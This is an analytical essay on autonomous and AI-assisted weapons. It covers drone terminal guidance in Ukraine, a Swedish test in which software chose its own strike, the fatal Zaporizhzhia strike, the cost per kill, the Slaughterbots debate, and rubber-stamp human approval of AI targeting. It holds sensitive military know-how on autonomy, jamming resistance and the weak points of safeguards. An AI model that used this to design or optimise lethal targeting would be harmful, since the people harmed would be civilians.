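In Ukraine, a person usually still picks the target. The pilot flies the drone by video and locks onto the target when it comes into view. Software then steers the last stretch, which is called terminal guidance. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), from an independent Russian news outlet, reports that until recently machine vision had seen large-scale use only in this final stage. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from a Washington think tank, reports that AI handles tasks such as tracking a target or navigating the last mile, but that these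 systems typically don't find, select and engage targets by themselves. Drones that operate without a constant live link have become fairly common in Ukraine, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

The operator can watch the drone's approach, and may be able to call off the strike, until the link is lost. Suppose the link drops when the drone is 500 metres from a parked truck and flying at 25 metres a second. The drone arrives 20 seconds later, and in that time a person can walk 28 metres. It hits the truck the operator chose even if a family has walked up to it since the link dropped.

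The pilot also loses the chance to correct a mistake. If the tracking software switches to a different truck after the pilot's screen has gone blank, the pilot will not know, whereas a soldier with a SMASH sight could see the lock move.

The pilot also can't see what the drone hit. Somebody has to check with another drone or from the ground, and even then they can't tell from a burnt truck whether it was the intended target. Any success rate for terminal guidance therefore needs careful reading, because a count of destroyed vehicles would include some that nobody meant to attack.

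Terminal guidance may still be safer for bystanders, because a drone that loses its link without it can crash anywhere, while one that holds its lock at least goes where a person sent it. But the software also makes it worthwhile for pilots with a poor link to attempt attacks they would otherwise have given up, much as the TrackingPoint rifle encouraged longer shots.

An operator may be unable to check a target just before the strike even if every communication link works. In January 2026 the drone company Auterion demonstrated an attack in Florida in which one operator assigned objectives to three drones and authorised the strikes. The drones then flew to three separate targets and hit them all, according to the company's account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. If three drones arrive within a few seconds of each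 other, one person can't study all three approaches, so an operator watching one target would probably miss a child near either of the others.

### A type of target inside an area

When a person approves an area for attack, they give permission before anyone knows exactly what the drone will attack. A drone in Sweden attacked with this kind of approval in a January 2026 test, which drew wider attention only in September. It flew over a snow-covered range and detected several objects. The software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable of them, and the drone bombed it.

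People set the drone's limits by defining the mission, and someone pressed a button to start it, according to InternetUA. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. A pilot stayed connected throughout but never took over. The drone could therefore choose a target without help from the ground, but nobody tested whether the pilot could have stopped it in time.

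The drone was ALMA, a loitering munition that the arms company BAE Systems Bofors presented as a concept that month, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up*. The software came from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. Headlines called it "NATO-backed" because NATO's programme for defence start-ups had selected Scaleout in February 2025 for a project on aerial reconnaissance, as Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) explains. This support for the company doesn't mean that NATO ran the strike test or endorsed this use of the software. BAE's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike.

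Staff at a test range know which vehicles are parked there, but in a war the person who presses the button may not. This matters because a drone that ranks targets will always rank something highest, even if the only vehicles in the area are a tractor and an ambulance. The drone needs a further rule to determine when nothing is good enough to attack. The published accounts of the Swedish test don't describe such a rule, though a sensible design would include one.

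Approving a type of target across an area permits more than locking onto one truck. If a person approves "armoured vehicles in this valley", the drone may attack anything there that its software takes for an armoured vehicle, including one that arrives later. The scope of the approval therefore depends partly on the software. Scaleout, which specialises in AI models that users can keep updating, argues that military models must adapt as conditions change. That is probably true, but an update could also change what the software counts as an armoured vehicle. A commander who learned the software's limits last month might approve the same area today and unknowingly permit attacks on different targets.

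British companies tried a different sequence in Wales. Two drones in a group of eight scouted ahead while the rest tracked targets. The drones picked the targets, and a person then approved the strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). Because the approval came after the drones had found something, the person had particular targets to judge and could reject a bad choice. The approval might still be hasty, especially if it covers several targets at once.

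### Drones that choose for themselves

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that ten drones in a test cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input into the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed this. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to an article in Small Wars Journal. Kokhanovskyy wants the rules changed to let him automate his drones further, so his account needs independent confirmation.

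There is better evidence that Ukraine is working on such weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the armed forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, nobody has reported any deaths from those attacks. That is weak evidence that nobody died, because a drone without a link can't send back information about whom it has killed.

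### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. One of them failed to get round an apartment building, crashed into a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

A New York Times investigation published in August relied on Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software chose the exact target once it got close. The target was most likely the station's propane tanks, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

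Investigators had several reasons to think that software was in control:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering by video. But DroneXL points out that a drone can also fly to coordinates set before launch, which needs no AI.
- The drones carried small computers, which a drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would not need. Yet another Russian drone had used the same kind of computer to find its way by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. The computer might have been there just for navigation.
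- The computer was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they could read its stored images of the terrain, and also code showing which objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack. A drone that only has to navigate doesn't need to recognise propane tanks.

The code is by far the most important evidence and the hardest for outsiders to check. Officials showed the newspaper's reporters two drones that had not exploded, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. Meduza notes that the newspaper's article shows no wreckage from the fatal drone. DroneXL says that wreckage from the 6 July strike did contain these computers. The fatal drone probably worked much like the others in the group, but readers have to take the officials' word for what was in it.

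Ukraine is also a party to the war and has an interest in exposing what Russia does. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident. Still, Ukrainian officials let reporters see and photograph hardware, and three days earlier the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov had described a strike by a similar drone without a control antenna. It is very likely that nobody was steering the drone, and fairly likely that it could choose a target.

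It is less clear whether the drone had chosen a target when it crashed. The code shows what the drone could do, but only a record of the flight could show what it did. The software may have recognised the propane tanks and been steering towards them when the drone hit the building. Or the drone may still have been following its planned route and hit the wall before the software recognised anything, in which case a navigation failure killed three people.

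News reports called the drone "fully autonomous", a term that can hide how much people had decided. People trained the software to attack particular objects and sent the drone to a petrol station next to an apartment building. The software did not decide to attack a petrol station in a city, but whether it selected the target depends on what counts as the target. The flight is usually described as an attack on the propane tanks, which the software selected. It can also be described as an attack on the station, which a person selected, leaving the software to choose only which part to hit.

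Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor said Russian drones had hit the city's petrol stations 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people. It isn't clear how many of those drones were autonomous, so the figures can't show whether software made the attacks more dangerous. Local air defence officials said the autonomous tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and that they did not know why.

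A pilot with a working video link might have steered round the building, or seen the people sheltering and turned away. But a pilot ordered to hit a petrol station in a city might have carried on. Better software wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because a drone without this fault would have flown round the building and reached the propane tanks, where an explosion could have killed more people. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so that they can fix them.

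Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The claim covers only Russia, so it doesn't rule out earlier such deaths caused by others. It also depends on what wreckage investigators recover, since a drone that sends no signals and destroys itself leaves little else to examine.

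### Permission for a scene that has changed

A person who authorizes a strike relies on information about the scene that becomes outdated while the weapon flies or waits. Commanders have a legal duty to verify their targets, but a check before launch cannot detect later changes.

To illustrate how quickly a check goes out of date, the table shows how far from the target a person could have been at the time of the check and still reach it before the drone. It assumes a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second and a car speed of 50 kilometres an hour.

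| Time since the check | Distance on foot | Distance by car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 28 m | 280 m |
| 1 minute | 84 m | 830 m |
| 10 minutes | 840 m | 8.3 km |
| 30 minutes | 2.5 km | 25 km |

To be sure that nobody could walk up to a target within ten minutes, a commander would need to know that there was no one within 840 metres of it, an area of about 2.2 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so a wait ten times as long requires checking an area a hundred times as large. Such checks are feasible at sea or in a desert, but not in a city if the wait is longer than a few seconds.

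Waiting longer also exposes more people to the software's mistakes, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a loitering munition watches a road for military trucks, and its software wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in a thousand. If 200 civilian vehicles and no military trucks pass in an hour, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 18 percent. Over five minutes at the same rate of traffic, the chance is less than 2 percent.

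A strike can be a mistake even if the drone matches its target correctly, because the situation may have changed since the last human command. A commander might approve an attack on army trucks because they are bringing ammunition to the front. Half an hour later, the same trucks may come back full of wounded soldiers or fleeing villagers. A person who saw them might realise that the reason for the attack had gone, but the drone checks only whether the trucks fit the target profile.

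The Harpy attacks air defence radars, which are better suited to a drone that waits for its target. A working radar of this kind is nearly always military, and its signal identifies it, so the drone is much less likely to strike the wrong thing. But an army can drive a mobile radar into a crowded street, and a drone that homes in on the signal may have no information about the people there.

### Recall, time limits and area limits

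An army can try to prevent harm from an old permission to strike by recalling the drone, setting the permission to expire or limiting where the drone may strike.

Of these, only recall lets a person respond to something nobody expected. If a school bus stops beside the target, an operator who sees it can call off the attack. But recall requires a working link, an operator who is watching and enough time for the drone to turn away. All three can be missing at the same time, and an operator in charge of ten drones may be looking at the wrong screen.

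As with a gun drone, designers could make a lost radio link cancel the drone's permission to attack. This would protect bystanders, but an enemy could then stop every such drone by jamming its radio. Resistance to jamming is a main reason for letting drones finish attacks alone, so an army that buys them for this reason is unlikely to accept this safeguard. Recall is therefore most dependable when the enemy can do little to interfere with the link, which is also when the army least needs a drone that can attack without an operator.

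A time limit works without a link, because the drone needs only a clock and something harmless to do when the time runs out, such as coming down in an empty field. It limits how old a permission can get but doesn't account for changes before then, since a ten-minute permission is as valid in its last second as in its first. An army also has a reason to set long limits, because it may lose a drone each time a limit expires, although many one-way drones are cheap enough that this shouldn't matter much.

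The acceptable time between the last human command and the strike depends on the place as well as the weapon. Half an hour may be reasonable against warships far from any shipping lane, but beside a busy road, a car that was 830 metres away when the operator last looked could reach the target area within a minute.

An area limit keeps the drone away from places where the commander knows there are civilians. Like a time limit, it works after the link is lost, and people can check it on a map before launch. But it doesn't keep civilians out of the area where the drone can strike, and a family can walk in without knowing the area exists. The limit can also make attacks inside it easier to excuse, as with the soldiers in Gaza who said they attacked anyone who crossed a line that wasn't marked on the ground.

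The drone also has to calculate its position correctly. If it navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures, fresh snow or a recently destroyed building could cause an error that puts it on the wrong side of the boundary. The boundary would not stop it, because its calculated position would still be inside.

Limits on time and area work better together. A drone that may strike for five minutes within a small stretch of open water can encounter far fewer people than one with a day to search a province. But these limits normally concern where and when a drone may attack, and it can also kill people on the way there. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators had aimed at a single petrol station, a very small area, but the drone exploded outside it, beside a building it was supposed to fly around.

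## What precise killing costs

A computer that aims a gun or steers a drone does work that once took a trained marksman, which should make it cheaper to kill one chosen person. The attacker still needs equipment, has to find the target and confirm their identity, and may die in the attempt. A government that orders the killing must also deal with the political consequences.

### Skill and equipment

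Automated aiming most clearly reduces the skill needed to shoot accurately. Novices with TrackingPoint rifles hit targets at distances that are difficult for military snipers, and the Bullfrog's maker says soldiers qualified on it in under half an hour. But snipers spend much of their training learning to hide, observe and judge what they see, and no fire control system replaces those skills.

With these sights, the army needs less skill from its soldiers but spends more on equipment. Britain's first order of SMASH sights works out at about £20,000 each, far more than an ordinary infantry rifle, though the price may include training and support. That is poor value for a soldier who already shoots well, but it may be good value for a reservist with a week to prepare.

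The drones themselves have become cheap. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025), a US Army War College article, an army can build more than 130 first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by video, for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds and the missile never misses, the army gets 13 successes with drones for the price of one with the missile. This comparison leaves out the people who fly and repair the drones, and Davis accepts that more drones currently mean more people.

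### What Ukraine pays

Ukrainian officials have published figures for the cost of killing a soldier. Robert Brovdi, who commands the country's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, told Reuters in June 2026 that the average over the past year was about $918, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (2026). DroneXL (2026) reported $878 in March.

Euromaidan Press' *$3,032 to kill a soldier on whom Russia spends $65,000* reports a much higher figure from Mission Control, a Ukrainian system that records the costs and results of drone missions. Each soldier hit in June cost Ukraine $3,032, while Russia spends roughly $65,000 to maintain one.

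The two figures probably count different things, since Brovdi's looks too low to include wages. His forces have also estimated the cost at $882 per confirmed strike on personnel and reported striking 90,470 people over 11 months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Strategy Leaves Russia Losing More Troops Than It Can Replace*. These numbers imply spending of about $80 million, which is not much to cover the drones and the wages of pilots, technicians and scouts.

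All these figures come from a country at war, which has an interest in making its campaign look efficient. Drone crews submit videos of their hits to earn points that they can exchange for more drones, which provides some check on the figures. A soldier is worth 12 points, according to Fortune (2026).

Even $3,032 is cheap by military standards, but it is weak evidence that automated aiming made killing cheap, because people fly most of these drones. In October 2025 Paul Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, most of them remotely controlled by people. Terminal guidance helps some of them over the last stretch of the flight, so fewer should be wasted. But most of the saving probably comes from combining a very cheap aircraft with a human pilot.

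### Finding the right person

The low prices also depend on where the killing happens. A person in a Russian trench is very probably a Russian soldier, so the pilot doesn't need to know who he is. Finding one particular person, or one fighter among civilians, takes much more work. Davis writes that American analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan had to go through more than 168 hours of video, a full week, for each target.

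That workload led the US military to adopt AI tools for sorting the video. AI can therefore reduce the work of finding people too, but searching footage and aiming a gun take different software, so an army with perfect aim could still need a week of video to find its target.

The 2020 killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh illustrates how little aiming can contribute to the total cost. Software corrected the aim, but the planners first had to know who he was and which road he would take and when, and have a gun waiting there. The operation's budget isn't public, but better aim did not make the intelligence work cheaper.

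The need to identify people also limits what drones can do on a larger scale. In July 2026 the essay *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, published on LessWrong, an online forum known for its discussions of AI, argued that most of the technology for small autonomous weapons already exists. One reader replied that identifying people would remain the critical limit, because an army nearly always wants to kill fighters and spare the civilians around them. An army can save money by attacking people it hasn't identified, but then it kills civilians by mistake.

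### Risk and political consequences

Drone pilots are usually safer than soldiers who have to see their target directly. A soldier who fires a Javelin gives away his position with dust and heat, as Davis points out, while a drone pilot can work from a trench or deep inside a town. This safety comes mainly from remote control. Automated aiming adds to it by allowing longer shots, but a soldier with a SMASH sight still has to be somewhere the enemy can shoot back.

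The political consequences are harder to measure. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that machines will make wars easier to start and harder to finish, without making them cost-efficient or more precise. The first claim is plausible, because a government that risks few of its own soldiers has fewer deaths to justify at home. Again, this effect depends more on remote control than on aiming.

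Good aim can prevent the political damage caused by killing bystanders, as it did when it spared Fakhrizadeh's wife. It does little to prevent other kinds, such as retaliation for killing another country's leading scientist.

Cheap killing can also shape how a government tries to win. Fortune reports that Ukraine, under the war plan of its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, aims to eliminate at least 50,000 Russian troops a month. Low costs make such a target affordable, but they don't determine how many losses Russia will accept before it stops fighting. This fits the argument that machines won't make wars easier to finish, although countries fought long wars of attrition well before drones existed.

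### A reusable gun or a disposable drone

A gun drone costs more than a drone that destroys itself, but an army can use it again. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when the gun drone is worth the extra money.

Suppose a gun drone costs $40,000, survives 20 sorties (flights) on average and succeeds in half of them. It achieves ten successes before the army loses it, so each success costs $4,000. Suppose a one-way drone costs $500 and succeeds a quarter of the time. The army then uses up four drones, or $2,000, per success. The cost per success is the drone's price divided by the number of sorties it flies, and then by the share of sorties that succeed.

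| Invented case | Price | Sorties survived | Share that succeed | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gun drone | $40,000 | 20 | 50% | $4,000 |
| Gun drone that lasts twice as long | $40,000 | 40 | 50% | $2,000 |
| Gun drone that always succeeds | $40,000 | 20 | 100% | $2,000 |
| One-way drone | $500 | 1 | 25% | $2,000 |
| One-way drone with better guidance | $1,000 | 1 | 50% | $2,000 |

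The gun drone has to survive 40 sorties to match the one-way drone. If it survives only 20, it has to succeed every time just to match it.

Automated aiming can also improve one-way drones, but each attack then destroys a guidance computer. If the computer doubles the drone's price, it must also double the success rate to keep the cost per successful attack the same.

Including ammunition and labour would change these results. Labour costs may favour the gun drone, because its crew flies two sorties per success, compared with four for the one-way drone. If crew time cost $1,000 per sortie, both drones would cost $6,000 per success. However, each gun drone sortie probably takes more work, because the drone has to fly home and then needs reloading and repair.

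*Drone Wars Endgame*, another LessWrong essay, predicted that a sniper drone would be "more efficient than using suicide drones against soldiers". It also predicted that the drone would be too agile for ordinary gunfire and too cheap to be worth a good missile. If so, it might well survive 40 sorties.

Readers of *Drone Wars Endgame* doubted its case for sniper drones. One pointed out that a long, heavy barrel makes a drone bigger and more expensive. Another calculated that the drone would have to accelerate about five times as hard as existing drones could. On 9 December 2025 the author added an update admitting that sniper drones were not yet common.

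This still seems mostly true, despite the Chinese shooting tests and the clearance of the Cerberus drone for US buyers. Ukraine has tried almost every kind of drone but still relies on human snipers. It recently extended its points system to sniper units, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*.

The price of gun drones may be part of the problem. Vernon, in *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, argues that modern battlefields are so hostile that a drone must be either cheap enough to lose or capable enough to avoid all air defences. He thinks a $100,000 reconnaissance drone is probably neither. The same could easily be true of a $40,000 gun drone.

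Gun drones make more economic sense against people who can't shoot them down. If the hypothetical drone survived 200 sorties, each success would cost only $400. This may help explain why reports of gun drones shooting people come mainly from Gaza, where Israel's opponents have few ways to bring drones down.

### Precise mass

For decades, armies had to choose between many weapons and accurate ones. Davis reports that General James Rainey, who led the US Army's former Futures Command, said he had faced this choice throughout his career but that soldiers no longer would. The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls the combination of numbers and accuracy "precise mass", and was still urging the US Navy to adopt it in May 2026.

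Davis attributes the change largely to cheap electronics. A GPS receiver, for example, costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980. He also draws on Jevons's paradox, which is that when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, noticed that more efficient engines had increased the demand for coal.

If the paradox applies to killing, a lower cost per death could lead to more deaths without saving any money. Ukraine can afford to produce four million drones a year, according to Davis. Its drones caused 167,000 Russian casualties in roughly the first half of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026). That is a Ukrainian estimate, but even half that number would be more than 80,000 casualties.

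Cheap drones are also expensive to stop. The Houthis, the armed movement that attacked shipping in the Red Sea, use drones that cost between $2,000 and $20,000 each. Davis compares these with the US Navy's SM-3 interceptors, which cost more than $15 million each, at least 750 times as much. The comparison is slightly unfair because an interceptor may save a ship worth far more than the interceptor. Still, Davis is right that no navy can afford to keep shooting down cheap drones this way.

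Automated aiming probably saves the most money when it is used to shoot down drones. A rifle with a SMASH sight can bring down a small drone nearby with a few bullets, and the Bullfrog can do it with a short burst. Both are much cheaper to fire than the interceptors that protect ships from distant missiles, though they can't replace them. Flying interceptors have also become cheaper. One Ukrainian model costs about $5,000, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost*.

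Shooting down a drone also avoids most of the work that aiming can't reduce. The defender doesn't have to search for a drone that is already attacking, and only needs to know that it is hostile, rather than identify it from a week of video.

### The Slaughterbots dispute

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In the film, swarms of tiny drones identify people by their faces and kill them. Russell told Crowder (2017) that he wanted to show how autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

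Russell's argument is mainly about labour. He accepted that anyone with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, who would do the job better. But an attacker with tens of thousands of drones can't find a pilot for each one, so the drones have to be autonomous. On this view, better aim is only part of the danger, which comes mainly from no longer needing a person for every weapon.

Scharre, who had led the work on the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, dismissed the film as "very much science fiction" in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He agreed that the technology existed. But he thought the film relied on four doubtful assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

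- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defences against them exist.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Russell and three colleagues replied in January 2018. In extracts reproduced in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), they argued that mass-produced autonomous drones would probably cost less than assault rifles and be much cheaper to use, because nobody has to train, feed or transport a soldier for each one. They also doubted that defences would arrive in time. Britain had every reason to stop German bombers during the Blitz, they wrote, but after nine months its countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective.

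In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre predicted that armed groups would launch more and larger drone attacks, with increasing autonomy, but thought these were unlikely to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell said the remaining barrier was mass production. Scharre answered that a bigger threat would give people more reason to invest in countermeasures.

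Since then, countries have started to mass-produce small lethal drones, as Russell feared, though they use them as ordinary weapons of war. He was also right that defences would struggle. Davis reports that jamming has had mixed results, because both sides in Ukraine often adapt in less than 12 weeks, and that decades of promises about lasers have produced little. Brovdi credits drones with more than 90 percent of Russian battlefield losses. DroneXL reports that independent analysts put the share lower, but many drones clearly get past the defences.

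Scharre said that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones. That was too optimistic as a general answer, but not absurd. *Drone Wars Endgame* notes with surprise that soldiers in Ukraine still hang nets over roads to stop drones.

Russell and his colleagues predicted the role of autonomy less well. They expected production to rise sharply once one operator could launch thousands of drones. Instead, Ukraine was producing millions of drones a year while people still flew most of them, so a country at war could evidently train far more pilots than Russell had assumed. In January 2026, Bateman and Feldstein were still asking in *Every War Is Now a Drone War* why full autonomy had not appeared. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia that July could probably choose its own target, but it flew in a group of only about six.

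Scharre has been right so far on the main question, since no autonomous swarm is known to have killed people on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. He also correctly expected bigger attacks by armed groups, as the Houthi campaign showed. His doubts that such groups could get military-grade weapons look weaker. Iran made most of the Houthis' drones, and a government willing to supply an armed group has no reason to keep weapons from it.

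The film's scenario could still happen. Russian and Ukrainian developers are working on drones that find targets without a pilot, and the factories to build them in large numbers already exist. If those drones become reliable, the labour cost that Russell wrote about could fall quickly.

How cheap these drones would be depends on what counts as reliable. Russell told Crowder that a slaughterbot would need to be only 90 percent reliable, and that even 50 percent would be fine. That is true for an attacker who doesn't care who dies. If a drone misses, its owner loses a few hundred dollars and can send another, but sending another doesn't correct the mistake if the first one killed a farmer instead of a soldier. An army that wants to avoid such mistakes still has to pay somebody to check the target, and give that person enough time and information to say no.

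## Whether the person giving permission really decides

A person can have the power to reject a target and hardly ever use it. Suppose a computer suggests 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong, and someone must approve each one before an attack. The numbers are invented, and neither of the two reviewers in the table rejects a correct target.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of all suggestions approved |
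| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches half of the mistakes | 5 | 5 | 95% |
| Catches a tenth of the mistakes | 1 | 9 | 99% |

In both cases a human approved every attack, so both would satisfy a rule that requires human approval. The second reviewer lets through almost twice as many mistakes, but an army that checked only its approval records might not notice which reviewer it had, because approval rates of 95 and 99 percent look much alike.

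Automation bias is psychologists' term for accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

### When a robot disagrees

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily a machine could change people's minds in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each. Every picture had a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. After hearing a robot's opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

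The robot had warned them that it could be wrong. In fact its opinions were random, and it disagreed with half of their answers.

| Result | 135 students | 423 adults online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

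The online group's 41.3 percent is worse than tossing a coin. A random opinion is right half the time overall, but it is usually wrong when it contradicts someone who is right 65 percent of the time.

How human the robot seemed made little difference. Online participants still reversed 65.1 percent of their answers when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, which is closer to what a soldier would see on a screen.

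The participants had some reason to change their answers. They never learned whether any answer was correct, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Someone who is unsure and has a more accurate partner should often change their answer. The mistake was to believe, without any evidence, that the robot was more accurate.

Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to how armed forces identify targets, and they didn't recruit soldiers. Participants couldn't check the robot's advice because the symbol had disappeared, whereas a soldier with a SMASH sight can look at the target again. No one received advice from a human, so the experiments can't show that people defer more to machines than to each other.

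The results probably apply best to someone who approves targets from brief or poor pictures and seldom learns which approvals were mistakes. A pilot whose drone loses its link before striking is in roughly that position.

### What knowing about AI changes

An earlier experiment suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

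People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to people knowing enough about AI to be impressed by it but too little to recognise its limits.

This curve shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. The advice was correct about half the time, so many of the changes were improvements. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 people answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly.

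Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They estimate that in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18 percent for the public. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch if they were told that the AI had been tested extensively, but being told this made almost no difference to the public.

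Both rates are far lower than in Holbrook's experiments, partly because the researchers counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. The West Point figures seem to include rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong and matched the advice, so there was nothing to reverse. Participants in the easier rounds could also check the aircraft against a guide to its features, so they had less need to trust the advice.

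The cadet study is encouraging, but its setting was very different from combat. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and none was an officer yet. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference.

People may resist a machine more when it gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No one who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly, but this is weak evidence that no one did, since people often don't notice what has influenced them. Still, the responses suggest that a soldier might question a computer's advice on whether an attack is right but accept its advice on who the target is, which is the kind that targeting software mostly gives.

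### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers in Gaza had approved targets with almost no checking. An AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), one source described the human staff as often only a "rubber stamp". The source usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

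Intelligence officers said the army knew that Lavender was only 90 percent accurate (Meyer, 2024, *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*). Its list reportedly grew to as many as 37,000 people. If a tenth of them were listed by mistake, that would be 3,700 people, and checking that each target was a man would have caught only the women among them.

The IDF, Israel's army, denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It told The Guardian that the system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

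A later Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, supports parts of both accounts. Checks took from three minutes to five hours. But the army had cut the pieces of human-sourced intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one, and one person said the only confirmation required at certain times was that the target was male. Three people also told the newspaper that Lavender scored how likely someone was to be a militant, which contradicts the army's denial.

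The Post's investigation describes some attacks in which nobody checked Lavender's predictions, so Kahn and colleagues go too far in citing it for their view that the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. Twenty seconds is probably a poor guide to the typical check, but some approvals early in the war likely involved almost no scrutiny. Most of the sources are anonymous, so it's hard to say how many approvals were like this.

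The army had enough staff to check the names more slowly. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed its target centre. Working ten-hour days, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in less than two weeks. They also had other targets to check, so it would have taken longer in practice, but the army could have chosen to wait. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the reported haste to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers and tired analysts.

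Even a careful reviewer can approve a terrible mistake if the information is bad. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

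EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision in the Minab strike. If he is right, requiring a human decision did not save the school. Someone who had only the old images could have studied them for an hour and become more confident in the mistake.

### Remedies for weak supervision

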